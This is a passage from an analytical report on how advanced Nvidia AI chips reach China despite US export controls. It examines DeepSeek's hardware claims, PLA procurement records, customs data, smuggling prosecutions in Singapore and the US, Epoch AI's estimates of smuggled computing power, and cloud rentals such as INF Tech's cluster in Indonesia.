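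The officials' estimate now looks much too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. On that estimate, Chinese companies together could have obtained 115,000, but this does not mean that any of those chips went to Yiwu. A developer who wants land, electricity and official approval has an incentive to promise the best chips and can install others later. The November 2025 order against foreign chips gave any operator with state funding another reason to change the plan.

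C4ADS (2026) has since found references to American and Taiwanese technology in documents on Xinjiang data centre projects from 2024 and 2025, though some of that technology may be below the export control thresholds. The approvals are most useful to investigators as a list of places to watch, because they identify the sites, the companies and the amount of computing planned.

### The hardware DeepSeek declared

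AI developers often publish a technical report with a new model, and some of these reports describe the hardware. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million GPU-hours. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell in China until the US export rules of October 2023.

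An outsider can test whether that was enough hardware. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters and reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

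One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point. Dividing the total by 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10 billion seconds, gives some 330 trillion operations a second for each chip. An H800 can in theory perform about 990 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the calculation. The chips would have run at between 17% and 33% of their peak, which is believable for a large training run. All 2,048 chips together would have finished in about 57 days.

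So DeepSeek did not need a larger secret cluster to train V3. The calculation would give the same result for H100s, which have the same processing speed as H800s, so the link speed in the report is better evidence of which chip DeepSeek used. DeepSeek gives 160 gigabytes per second between chips in the same server, which is the speed expected of an H800 and much slower than an H100.

Nvidia's own documents also suggest that DeepSeek trained on H800s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help to get more out of its H800s. The evidence that DeepSeek trained on these chips is therefore good, but it doesn't rule out that the company had other chips for other work, and the declared GPU-hours leave out its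 earlier experiments.

### The Blackwell allegation

DeepSeek has disclosed less about V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that engineers had validated one technique for speeding up the model on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), from a local government website, correctly describes this as validation. Fortune (2026) went further, writing that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Ascend chips.

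The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, drawing on Reuters, reports Huawei's claim that its chips did part of the training for Flash, the smaller version of V4. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), researchers describe post-training V4 models on a Huawei cluster. Post-training refines a model that already works, so their success does not indicate what chips DeepSeek used for the initial training, which usually takes far more computing.

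In December 2025, The Information had already cited unnamed sources who said that DeepSeek was developing the new model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays the allegation that smugglers installed the chips in data centres in permitted countries, waited until server companies had inspected them, and then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China.

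In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy said that Beijing opposed the "expansive use of export controls", a response that does not address the allegation. Asia Business Daily reported that DeepSeek maintained, as of mid-2025, that it trained its models on Chinese chips and less powerful Nvidia ones.

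The official may well have had access to intelligence, and the press account is consistent with the official's. But the two may share a source, and neither came with a document that others could examine. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of American chips. If it did, finding no such indicators in V4 would not count against the allegation.

A trained model is a file of numbers with no reliable mark of the chips that produced it. The V4 report contains a few clues, but they have innocent explanations. It describes software that uses a feature Nvidia introduced with the H100's generation, which includes the H800s that DeepSeek lawfully owned. The model also does some calculations with 4-bit numbers, for which Blackwell chips have special circuits and H800s do not. But engineers can imitate those calculations on older chips, and Huawei's latest chips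 also support them. Satellite images of the Inner Mongolia site could help estimate how much power it uses, but identifying the chips inside would probably take purchase records, photographs or a witness.

### DeepSeek and the military

American officials have separately accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The approval suggests that the panel thought the evidence met the legal standard of reasonable cause, but the public can't judge whether it did without seeing that evidence.

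In October, the US government published a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the underlying order to late July. The ban covers the software that agencies use and provides no new evidence about DeepSeek's chips.

Chinese military buyers want DeepSeek's models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests from the thousands of PLA procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick have examined at CSET. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. Another wanted a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defence) that worked with DeepSeek and similar models.

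These requests do not show that DeepSeek cooperated, because it publishes its models for anyone to download and a contractor can build one into a military system without asking. To show a tie to the company, an analyst would need further evidence, such as a contract that DeepSeek itself had won or a record of its engineers adapting a model for the PLA.

### Does the PLA rely on American chips?

Costello, a WireScreen analyst, examined 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found more than 500 instances in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia chips by name or specification. They included units that simulate nuclear explosions and carry out cyberattacks, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). McFaul and Bresnick found a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared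 modelling. These requests are inconsistent with the argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, if he means that the PLA avoids them.

In these records, suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but nobody documented the final delivery. Costello's claim to the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military is therefore too strong. Still, it is hard to believe that so many units would keep advertising for chips over six years if suppliers never delivered any.

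Nvidia has a better case on whether the PLA depends on its chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far beyond the numbers in the records, and that China has millions more domestic chips than its military needs. Many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed required domestic technology. This seems to be a change, because an earlier CSET study of PLA purchase records identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from the documents they reviewed.

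However, Nvidia's comparison with the largest AI systems does not apply to the many military tasks that need far fewer than 100,000 chips. In January 2024, a PLA cyber security unit sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons, and that H200s would do this significantly faster than Chinese chips.

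After the controls tightened supplies, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute on the Entity List, failed to complete some purchases of American chips and had to advertise them again in another form. It probably would not have gone to this trouble if Chinese chips had served equally well. Costello found that the PLA took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements. Cheung similarly concludes in *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds* that the controls imposed meaningful constraints until January 2026. Still, the PLA managed with less, so American chips were useful to it but not indispensable, and the supply of Chinese chips has grown since.

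### Separating civil from military research

These records give some support to Tang and Tran's argument that military-civil fusion blurs the line between civilian and military buyers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which promotes the policy, also helps fund the Seven Sons and appoint their staff. Northwestern Polytechnical University asked for servers to process drone data, which could be used for a crop survey or a targeting system. According to The Wire China, most of the records it reviewed do not indicate how buyers will use the equipment.

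Yet the same records contain differences that officials could use. A PLA laboratory that models infrared signatures is clearly a military user. C4ADS includes Peking University's medical school among its examples for a hospital AI platform, but describes the school's ties to the defence industry as indirect. Even at the six of the Seven Sons with figures for 2019, only 13% to 26% of employed graduates had joined defence contractors. One Beihang graduate told The Wire China that military contracts made up only a small part of the university's work. This is only his impression, but it fits the employment figures.

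An organisation's place in the military system is easier to verify than a stated purpose, which can be false. It gives officials at least a rough order of priority: PLA units first, then universities on the Entity List, then the many institutions whose only connection to the military is a contract with a defence supplier. This ranking would be useless only if equipment moved freely between all of them, which the procurement records neither show nor rule out.

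The argument is more convincing for AI models than for chips. When a commercial laboratory trains a model on American hardware and publishes it, the PLA can use the model without having the chips. Checks on who holds the hardware would not prevent this, even if every licensed buyer were entirely civilian. To prevent it, a government would also have to limit the computing power of China's commercial laboratories and accept the harm to ordinary users.

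### Purchases that leave no public record

Public purchases account for very little of China's computing power. C4ADS counted 56 chips, about one for every 12,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025. Private companies such as Alibaba don't have to publish tenders for their own data centres, so multiplying the number of university purchases would not give a reliable estimate of the national total.

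The most secret military programmes are also likely to be missing from public tenders. Some official records conceal the buyer's name, which The Wire China takes as a general sign that the buyer is a sensitive state organisation, but a classified purchase may leave no public record at all. So researchers see only the PLA units that were willing to advertise. These units may be less secretive than the rest, or less experienced at buying restricted goods, and their requests could be a poor guide to what a nuclear weapons laboratory already has.

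Access to the records is shrinking too. In 2023, Chinese data providers began to restrict foreign users' access to company registers, patents and procurement documents, after American researchers had used such sources to study the PLA. Some government sites no longer open from foreign internet addresses. C4ADS and WireScreen hold their own collections of records, which makes their counts harder for outsiders to check.

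A fall in the number of tenders for Nvidia chips could mean that institutions were buying fewer of them, describing them less openly, or publishing tenders where foreigners cannot see them. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by also counting tenders for ordinary office computers on the same websites. If both counts fell by half, the most likely cause would be that researchers had lost access to some tenders. If only the Nvidia count fell, buyers might have switched to Chinese chips or stopped naming the American ones, and the technical requirements in the tenders might show which.

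## Trade records, smuggling cases and estimates of the total

Private Chinese companies do not have to publish tenders, but any chip they get from abroad must cross at least one border. Each crossing normally produces a customs declaration, which analysts can search for signs that the goods were going somewhere other than their stated destination.

### What a customs record contains

A customs declaration usually lists the sender, the receiver, the countries involved, the date, a short description of the goods, their quantity and value, and a goods code. Many governments publish only totals for each code and partner country. For some countries, including Vietnam and India, commercial data firms sell the individual records, so an analyst can follow one company's trade shipment by shipment.

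The first six digits of a customs code follow an international system that is too coarse to identify AI chips. An eight-GPU server can have the same code as an ordinary office server, and a loose GPU board may go under a code for computer parts. Analysts therefore rely on the description, which sometimes includes a model name such as "H100", or on the price. Ten servers with a declared value of $3 million, for example, are unlikely to be ordinary office servers.

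A re-export soon after import is the most direct sign of diversion. Suppose a Vietnamese firm imports 40 H100 servers from Taiwan on 3 March and sends 40 servers of similar value to Hong Kong on 12 March. It can hardly have bought them for its own use. Diversion is more likely still if the firm is new, has never traded in computers before or has no data centre. But customs records rarely include serial numbers, so analysts have to infer from quantity, description and value that the machines are the same. Re-exports can also be innocent, since owners send faulty boards abroad for repair, and factories in Vietnam and Malaysia import parts and export finished servers.

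Comparing servers with electricity supply, which might have exposed Company-1 in the Super Micro case, also works for a whole country. If a country imports 5,000 eight-GPU servers in a year, they need about 50 megawatts. If its data centres have only 20 megawatts available for them, three-fifths of the servers must be in storage, awaiting a new building, or somewhere else. The comparison works badly during a construction boom, when companies may import servers months before they have the electricity for them.

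Conclusions drawn from national trade totals can depend on which goods the analyst groups together. DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, separated China's exports of processors from its exports of memory chips. It found that processor exports to Malaysia had stagnated while those to Vietnam had grown, although both countries had become more important destinations for memory chips. An analyst who used the combined figures to look for a processor hub might have investigated the wrong country.

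Matching trends are also weak evidence. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a report on goods rerouted to avoid tariffs, notes that China's share of American imports fell after 2018 while several other countries' shares rose. The report treats this as a reason to investigate, and accepts that some of the shift reflects factories that really moved.

### Fifty shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

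C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At the price of about $37,000 per chip mentioned earlier, the average shipment would be roughly one eight-GPU server, and all 50 would contain about 360 chips.

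In earlier work for The New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips. The company also sent out similar hardware. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, used the same kind of data to trace six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. One route went through a Vietnamese company with nearly the same name as the recipient in Suzhou, so the next step would be to compare the two companies' register entries.

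These investigators could find the shipments because someone had described the chips more or less truthfully on a customs form, which a careful smuggler would not do. The records are therefore good evidence that chips move along these routes, but a poor guide to how many.

### Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales

Company accounts can be more misleading than customs forms about where chips go. In one quarter, Nvidia billed 22% of its sales to customers in Singapore (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). This made Singapore look like Nvidia's largest market after the United States, but in February 2025 a Singaporean minister told parliament that products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Many multinational companies buy through an office in Singapore and have the hardware sent straight to data centres in other countries.

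The 22% figure is therefore not evidence of smuggling, but the minister's figure doesn't rule it out. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the financial year ending January 2025, so 1% is still about $1.3 billion. The minister's figure may also leave out chips that arrived inside servers from Dell or Super Micro, since Nvidia would have sold those chips to the server builder.

### False end users in Singapore

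Singapore's prosecutors treat the diversion of servers as fraud against the seller. According to Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three senior officers of the Aperia group allegedly conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user. Police also allege that Li Ming, who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life, told Super Micro in November 2023 that his company would hold the servers and lease them to others.

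To win such a case, prosecutors must show that the statements were false. They don't have to show that the servers reached China, so even a conviction might leave the servers' destination unknown. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that preliminary investigations found the servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia.

In November 2026 police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies where he held senior posts, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. At eight chips per server, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips, although officials have said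 only that the servers in the case might contain Nvidia chips.

The home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Tan traces the case to an American investigation into DeepSeek. The minister was in a better position to know, though publicity about DeepSeek may have prompted the tip. Police have investigated 22 people and companies since February 2025, according to Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), and have charged five people and six companies.

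### Hao Global and other American cases

The evidence is firmer for Hao Global, a Houston company, because it and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. His first order was for 60 boards that can each carry eight H100s. He told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a later order of 300 boards, he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, although a Hong Kong logistics firm had sent him the deposit. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo said the customer had falsified his identity,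 paperwork and compliance assurances.

Customs data would have been little help to investigators in this case. Lenovo believed it was selling domestically or to a permitted country, and prosecutors allege that people working with Hsu later relabelled chips and declared them as ordinary computer parts, so a search for "H100" would have missed them. Bank records were more useful because they showed that more than $50 million of Hao Global's funding came from China.

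In February 2025 BIS agents detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta, but the smuggling continued by another route. In May the agents received information about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover agent and then quietly removed the chips. According to The Wire China, the smugglers believed thieves had taken the goods, and someone connected with the buyer paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. Prosecutors charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty.

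Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips. Epoch AI, citing his plea deal, counts 1,776 of them, about a quarter, as having reached China. News reports of smuggling cases often give the value of the orders, which can be several times the value of the chips that arrived.

Two other cases began with orders in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in Florida alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as part of a scheme that sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, after an FBI investigation, officers arrested three people accused of ordering 750 servers worth about $170 million and signing false certifications, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. An order of that size is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that any of the servers left the country.

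A property company that ordered AI chips would raise BIS's red flag about the buyer's line of business, but Aperia had a plausible reason to buy servers because its group included a cloud company. People who came forward helped investigators greatly in the Singapore and Houston cases. Erich Grunewald, Avellar's co-author, told The Wire China that BIS should be able to reward such people, and pointed to a bill in Congress that would strengthen the incentive to come forward. Because tips arrive unpredictably, it is hard to judge how many similar schemes go unreported.

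### Nvidia's denial and Huang's testimony

Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being smuggled. On 17 May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that Nvidia's customers monitored themselves and that its newest systems, at nearly two tons, were too big to hide in a backpack. But the alleged smugglers in these cases used freight companies and false papers, and mostly dealt in boards and servers far smaller than those systems.

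Huang's statement was hard to defend even then. Singapore had charged three men over false statements to server suppliers that February. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case also allege that some shipments took place in April and May 2025, around the time he spoke.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with the export controls and blamed a complicated supply chain in which other companies build and sell the computers.

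Accounts of the hearing differ on what Huang knew when he made the earlier statement. According to NPR, he said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, was diverting chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be doing so. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If NPR's account is right, Huang knew in May 2025 that officials took the possibility of diversion seriously, though an investigation does not prove that it happened.

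His admission reveals very little about the scale of smuggling. Two days earlier, in nearly 12 hours before House lawmakers, he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). He told the Senate that he was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press. Nvidia evidently has no count of its smuggled chips that it is willing to publish, so the available totals come from outside researchers.

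### From allegations to an estimate

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its researchers listed allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They then converted the chips into H100-equivalents based on how fast they process 8-bit numbers. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and a B200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

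| Alleged source of diverted chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Super Micro case | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 |
| Eight smaller cases, including Hao Global | about 13,000 |
| Total as published | about 282,000 |

The servers in Singapore's November charges came from Aperia, so adding them to this table would probably count the same chips twice.

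Some smuggling never becomes public, so Epoch AI assumed a detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has become public. Its median assumption is 25%. Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives about 1.13 million, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 530,000 from the diversion evidence.

The division goes wrong because it treats every allegation as accurate and assumes that every missing chip went to China. Epoch AI assumes that the allegations are about 80% accurate overall. It also gives the two largest cases ranges of their own. In the Super Micro case it assumes, as mentioned earlier, that between half and all of the servers reached China, and for Megaspeed it allows for anything from no chips to 50,000. The middle of each range gives a rough reconstruction:

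- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000
- all other cases: about 28,000
- sum: about 190,000
- after the 80% adjustment: about 152,000
- divided by the 25% detection rate: about 610,000

This is much closer to 530,000. The remaining difference can come from the method, a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and calculates a total each time. The median of those totals need not match the total calculated from the middle values.

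The detection rate is the assumption that matters most. If the adjusted allegations stay at 152,000, a detection rate of 10% gives a total of 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection alone could produce nearly the whole range. Epoch AI gives a detection range of 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. A rate of 60% would give about 250,000.

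Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI chose a rate based partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It argues that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than drug trafficking because catching a repeat offender can reveal many earlier deals. Singapore's police traced 41 transactions between the same companies, which fits that argument. But a smuggler who made one large sale and closed the company would leave much less to find.

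The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up almost nine-tenths of the documented total. Neither allegation has been tested at trial. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the rough calculation above would give about 430,000 instead of 610,000.

### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI made another estimate from evidence about the Chinese black market, where brokers can sell the chips without breaking Chinese law. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each one sold in a year. It then scaled the result up to include chips that bypass such vendors, assuming that about 82% of the total passes through them.

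For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives a total of 120,000 chips. Dividing by 82% raises this to almost 150,000. Multiplying middle values tends to give too low a total, because a few vendors sell very large quantities and pull the average above the middle value. Epoch AI's simulation varies the vendors individually and also lets the whole market rise or fall together.

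The sales figures are the weakest part of this calculation. The reporters spoke to 25 of the distributors in one investigation and 11 in the other, and a broker may exaggerate to attract customers or advertise chips that a supplier has also offered to someone else. The upper limit for sales, 12,000 chips a year, is nearly 60 times the lower limit. For April to July 2025, when the United States also restricted Nvidia's H20, Epoch AI allowed for even larger sellers because the Financial Times had reported that one sold almost $400 million in chips.

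This approach gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then combined it with the diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000, and obtained 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined figure is surprisingly high, because Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate, and a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000.

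This happens because Epoch AI averaged the simulated draws, and both sets include some very large values. For example, if each method is equally likely to give 100, 200 or 600, both have a median of 200. The averages of the nine possible pairs are 100, 150, 150, 200, 350, 350, 400, 400 and 600, and their median is 350. The combined interval is narrower because averaging makes extreme results rarer. An average of 600, for instance, requires both methods to give 600.

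Averaging is debatable when both methods measure the same quantity. If one method gives a draw of 1.6 million and the other gives 200,000, at least one is wrong, and there is no particular reason to believe their average of 900,000. Favouring totals that are plausible under both methods would give a median nearer 600,000. The narrower interval also calls for some caution because several of the same smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence. Still, the difference between 600,000 and 660,000 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

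### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

In its October 2023 working paper, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled chips into China that year. It expected that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist later estimated for CNAS that smugglers had brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used their figure to project the volume for 2025.

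Epoch AI compared these estimates with its own in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

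About half of the gap comes from different assumptions about which models were smuggled. Over both years, Epoch AI's estimate is about 23% higher in number of chips but 47% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were newer models. The Super Micro indictment and reporting on the black market both support its view that large numbers of Blackwell chips reached China in 2025.

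The three estimates broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its assumptions about sales per vendor from CNAS. If the brokers exaggerated their sales, all three estimates are probably too high. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the most independent check because it relies on indictments and missing hardware, but it reaches a similar total only by using the untested detection rate. The researchers also know one another's work well, and Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist all gave Epoch AI feedback.

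### Using a national total

Epoch AI says its median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The published figures imply that China obtained roughly 1.1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents by importing chips legally or making its own. Smuggling would then account for about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the combined estimate and nearly three-fifths at the high end.

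Even the low end is too large for a defence planner to ignore, but the policy implications depend on the true share. If smuggling supplied a fifth, decisions about legal sales would matter more than any improvement in enforcement. BIS approved 879,000 chips for China in six months. If most were H200s and all arrived, they would exceed the median estimate for two years of smuggling. If smuggling supplied three-fifths, better enforcement could have more effect than stricter licensing.

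The estimates are less useful for judging whether a particular measure has worked. Epoch AI publishes figures for each quarter, but it divided its 2024 total among the quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced three months earlier. A rise from one quarter of 2024 to the next therefore reflects that assumption and cannot show whether a crackdown slowed the trade.

A total also doesn't show who has the chips. Epoch AI's black-market evidence concerns brokers and their sales, so the 660,000 H100-equivalents could be in a few large commercial clusters or spread across thousands of small purchases. The estimate would be the same whether or not a weapons laboratory had bought 200 of them. The figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

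## Cloud records of who rents computing power

A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without importing it. The company sends its program and data over the internet, servers in the Malaysian data centre run the program, and the results come back the same way. Providers sell this remote access as cloud computing, charging by the hour or leasing whole clusters for months or years. Location checks and customs records cannot identify such a user, but the cloud provider's records sometimes can.

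### What a provider knows about its customer

Cloud providers keep records mainly to bill their customers. The customer opens an account in a company's name and signs a contract that sets the number of chips, the rental period and the price. Software then assigns specific chips to the account and records when each assignment starts and stops for billing. The provider can also log the internet address of every machine that connects.

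| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration papers | Which company signed | Who owns that company |
| Payments | Who supplied the money | Whether the payer is also the user |
| Contract | Number of chips, period, declared purpose | Whether the purpose is true |
| Login addresses | Where connections appear to come from | Where the staff really are |
| Allotment and usage logs | Which chips served the account, and for how long | What the chips were calculating |

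These records are most useful together. Logins from Shanghai to a Singaporean company's account mean little if the company has an office in Shanghai. But if all the logins come from Shanghai, a Shanghai firm pays the bills and the Singaporean company has no staff, the provider has good reason to ask who the real customer is. Login addresses are the easiest of these records to disguise, because a customer can route its connection through another country. Payments are harder to disguise, because a bank has usually checked the payer's identity.

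Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting out raw computing power, as opposed to finished software. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment sent to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023) compared IaaS providers with chip sellers. A seller can check a buyer once, before the sale, and has no control over the chip afterwards. A provider can check the customer's identity again at any time, measure how much computing the customer uses, and end the service.

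The customer in the provider's records may not be the final user. Suppose a provider rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller divides them among five clients, one of which is acting for a developer in Hangzhou. The provider sees only one heavily used Singaporean account, and the reseller sees its five clients but not the developer. Tang and Tran cite reports that actors linked to China have reached cloud providers through such intermediaries.

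A provider could require resellers to disclose their clients, but a reseller has a commercial reason to refuse, since the provider might use that information to approach the clients directly. A US executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia

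The Wall Street Journal described a rental of this kind in November 2025. Nvidia had sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server builder in California. Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List, owned about a third of Aivres. The 50% affiliates rule did not apply to Aivres, because Inspur's stake was too small and the rule covered only foreign companies. Aivres sold 32 server racks with 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips in all, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. The customer for the computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health care.

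INF Tech told the newspaper it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said it served multinational customers from any country as long as they followed the rules. Nvidia said its staff vetted buyers before they received its products. Lawyers told the Journal the arrangement was legal provided INF Tech did not use the chips for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

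A location check would have found nothing wrong with this cluster. An inspector reading serial numbers would have found every chip in Indonesia, where the exporter had said they would be. A search of Indosat's owners would not have revealed INF Tech, which rented the cluster but held no shares in the company. The rental contract named INF Tech, but no rule at the time required Indosat to show it to BIS.

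### How US law treats a rental

For years, American export law barely restricted such rentals. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations cover exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS reasoned that someone who runs software on an American server but cannot download it receives none of these.

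There were exceptions. Under a BIS policy statement described by Avellar and Grunewald, Americans who help train an AI model may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS can also attach conditions on remote use to a chip licence. Besides the customer checks and the list of remote users already mentioned, the H200 licences for China prohibit unauthorised remote access by third parties, as Tang and Tran note.

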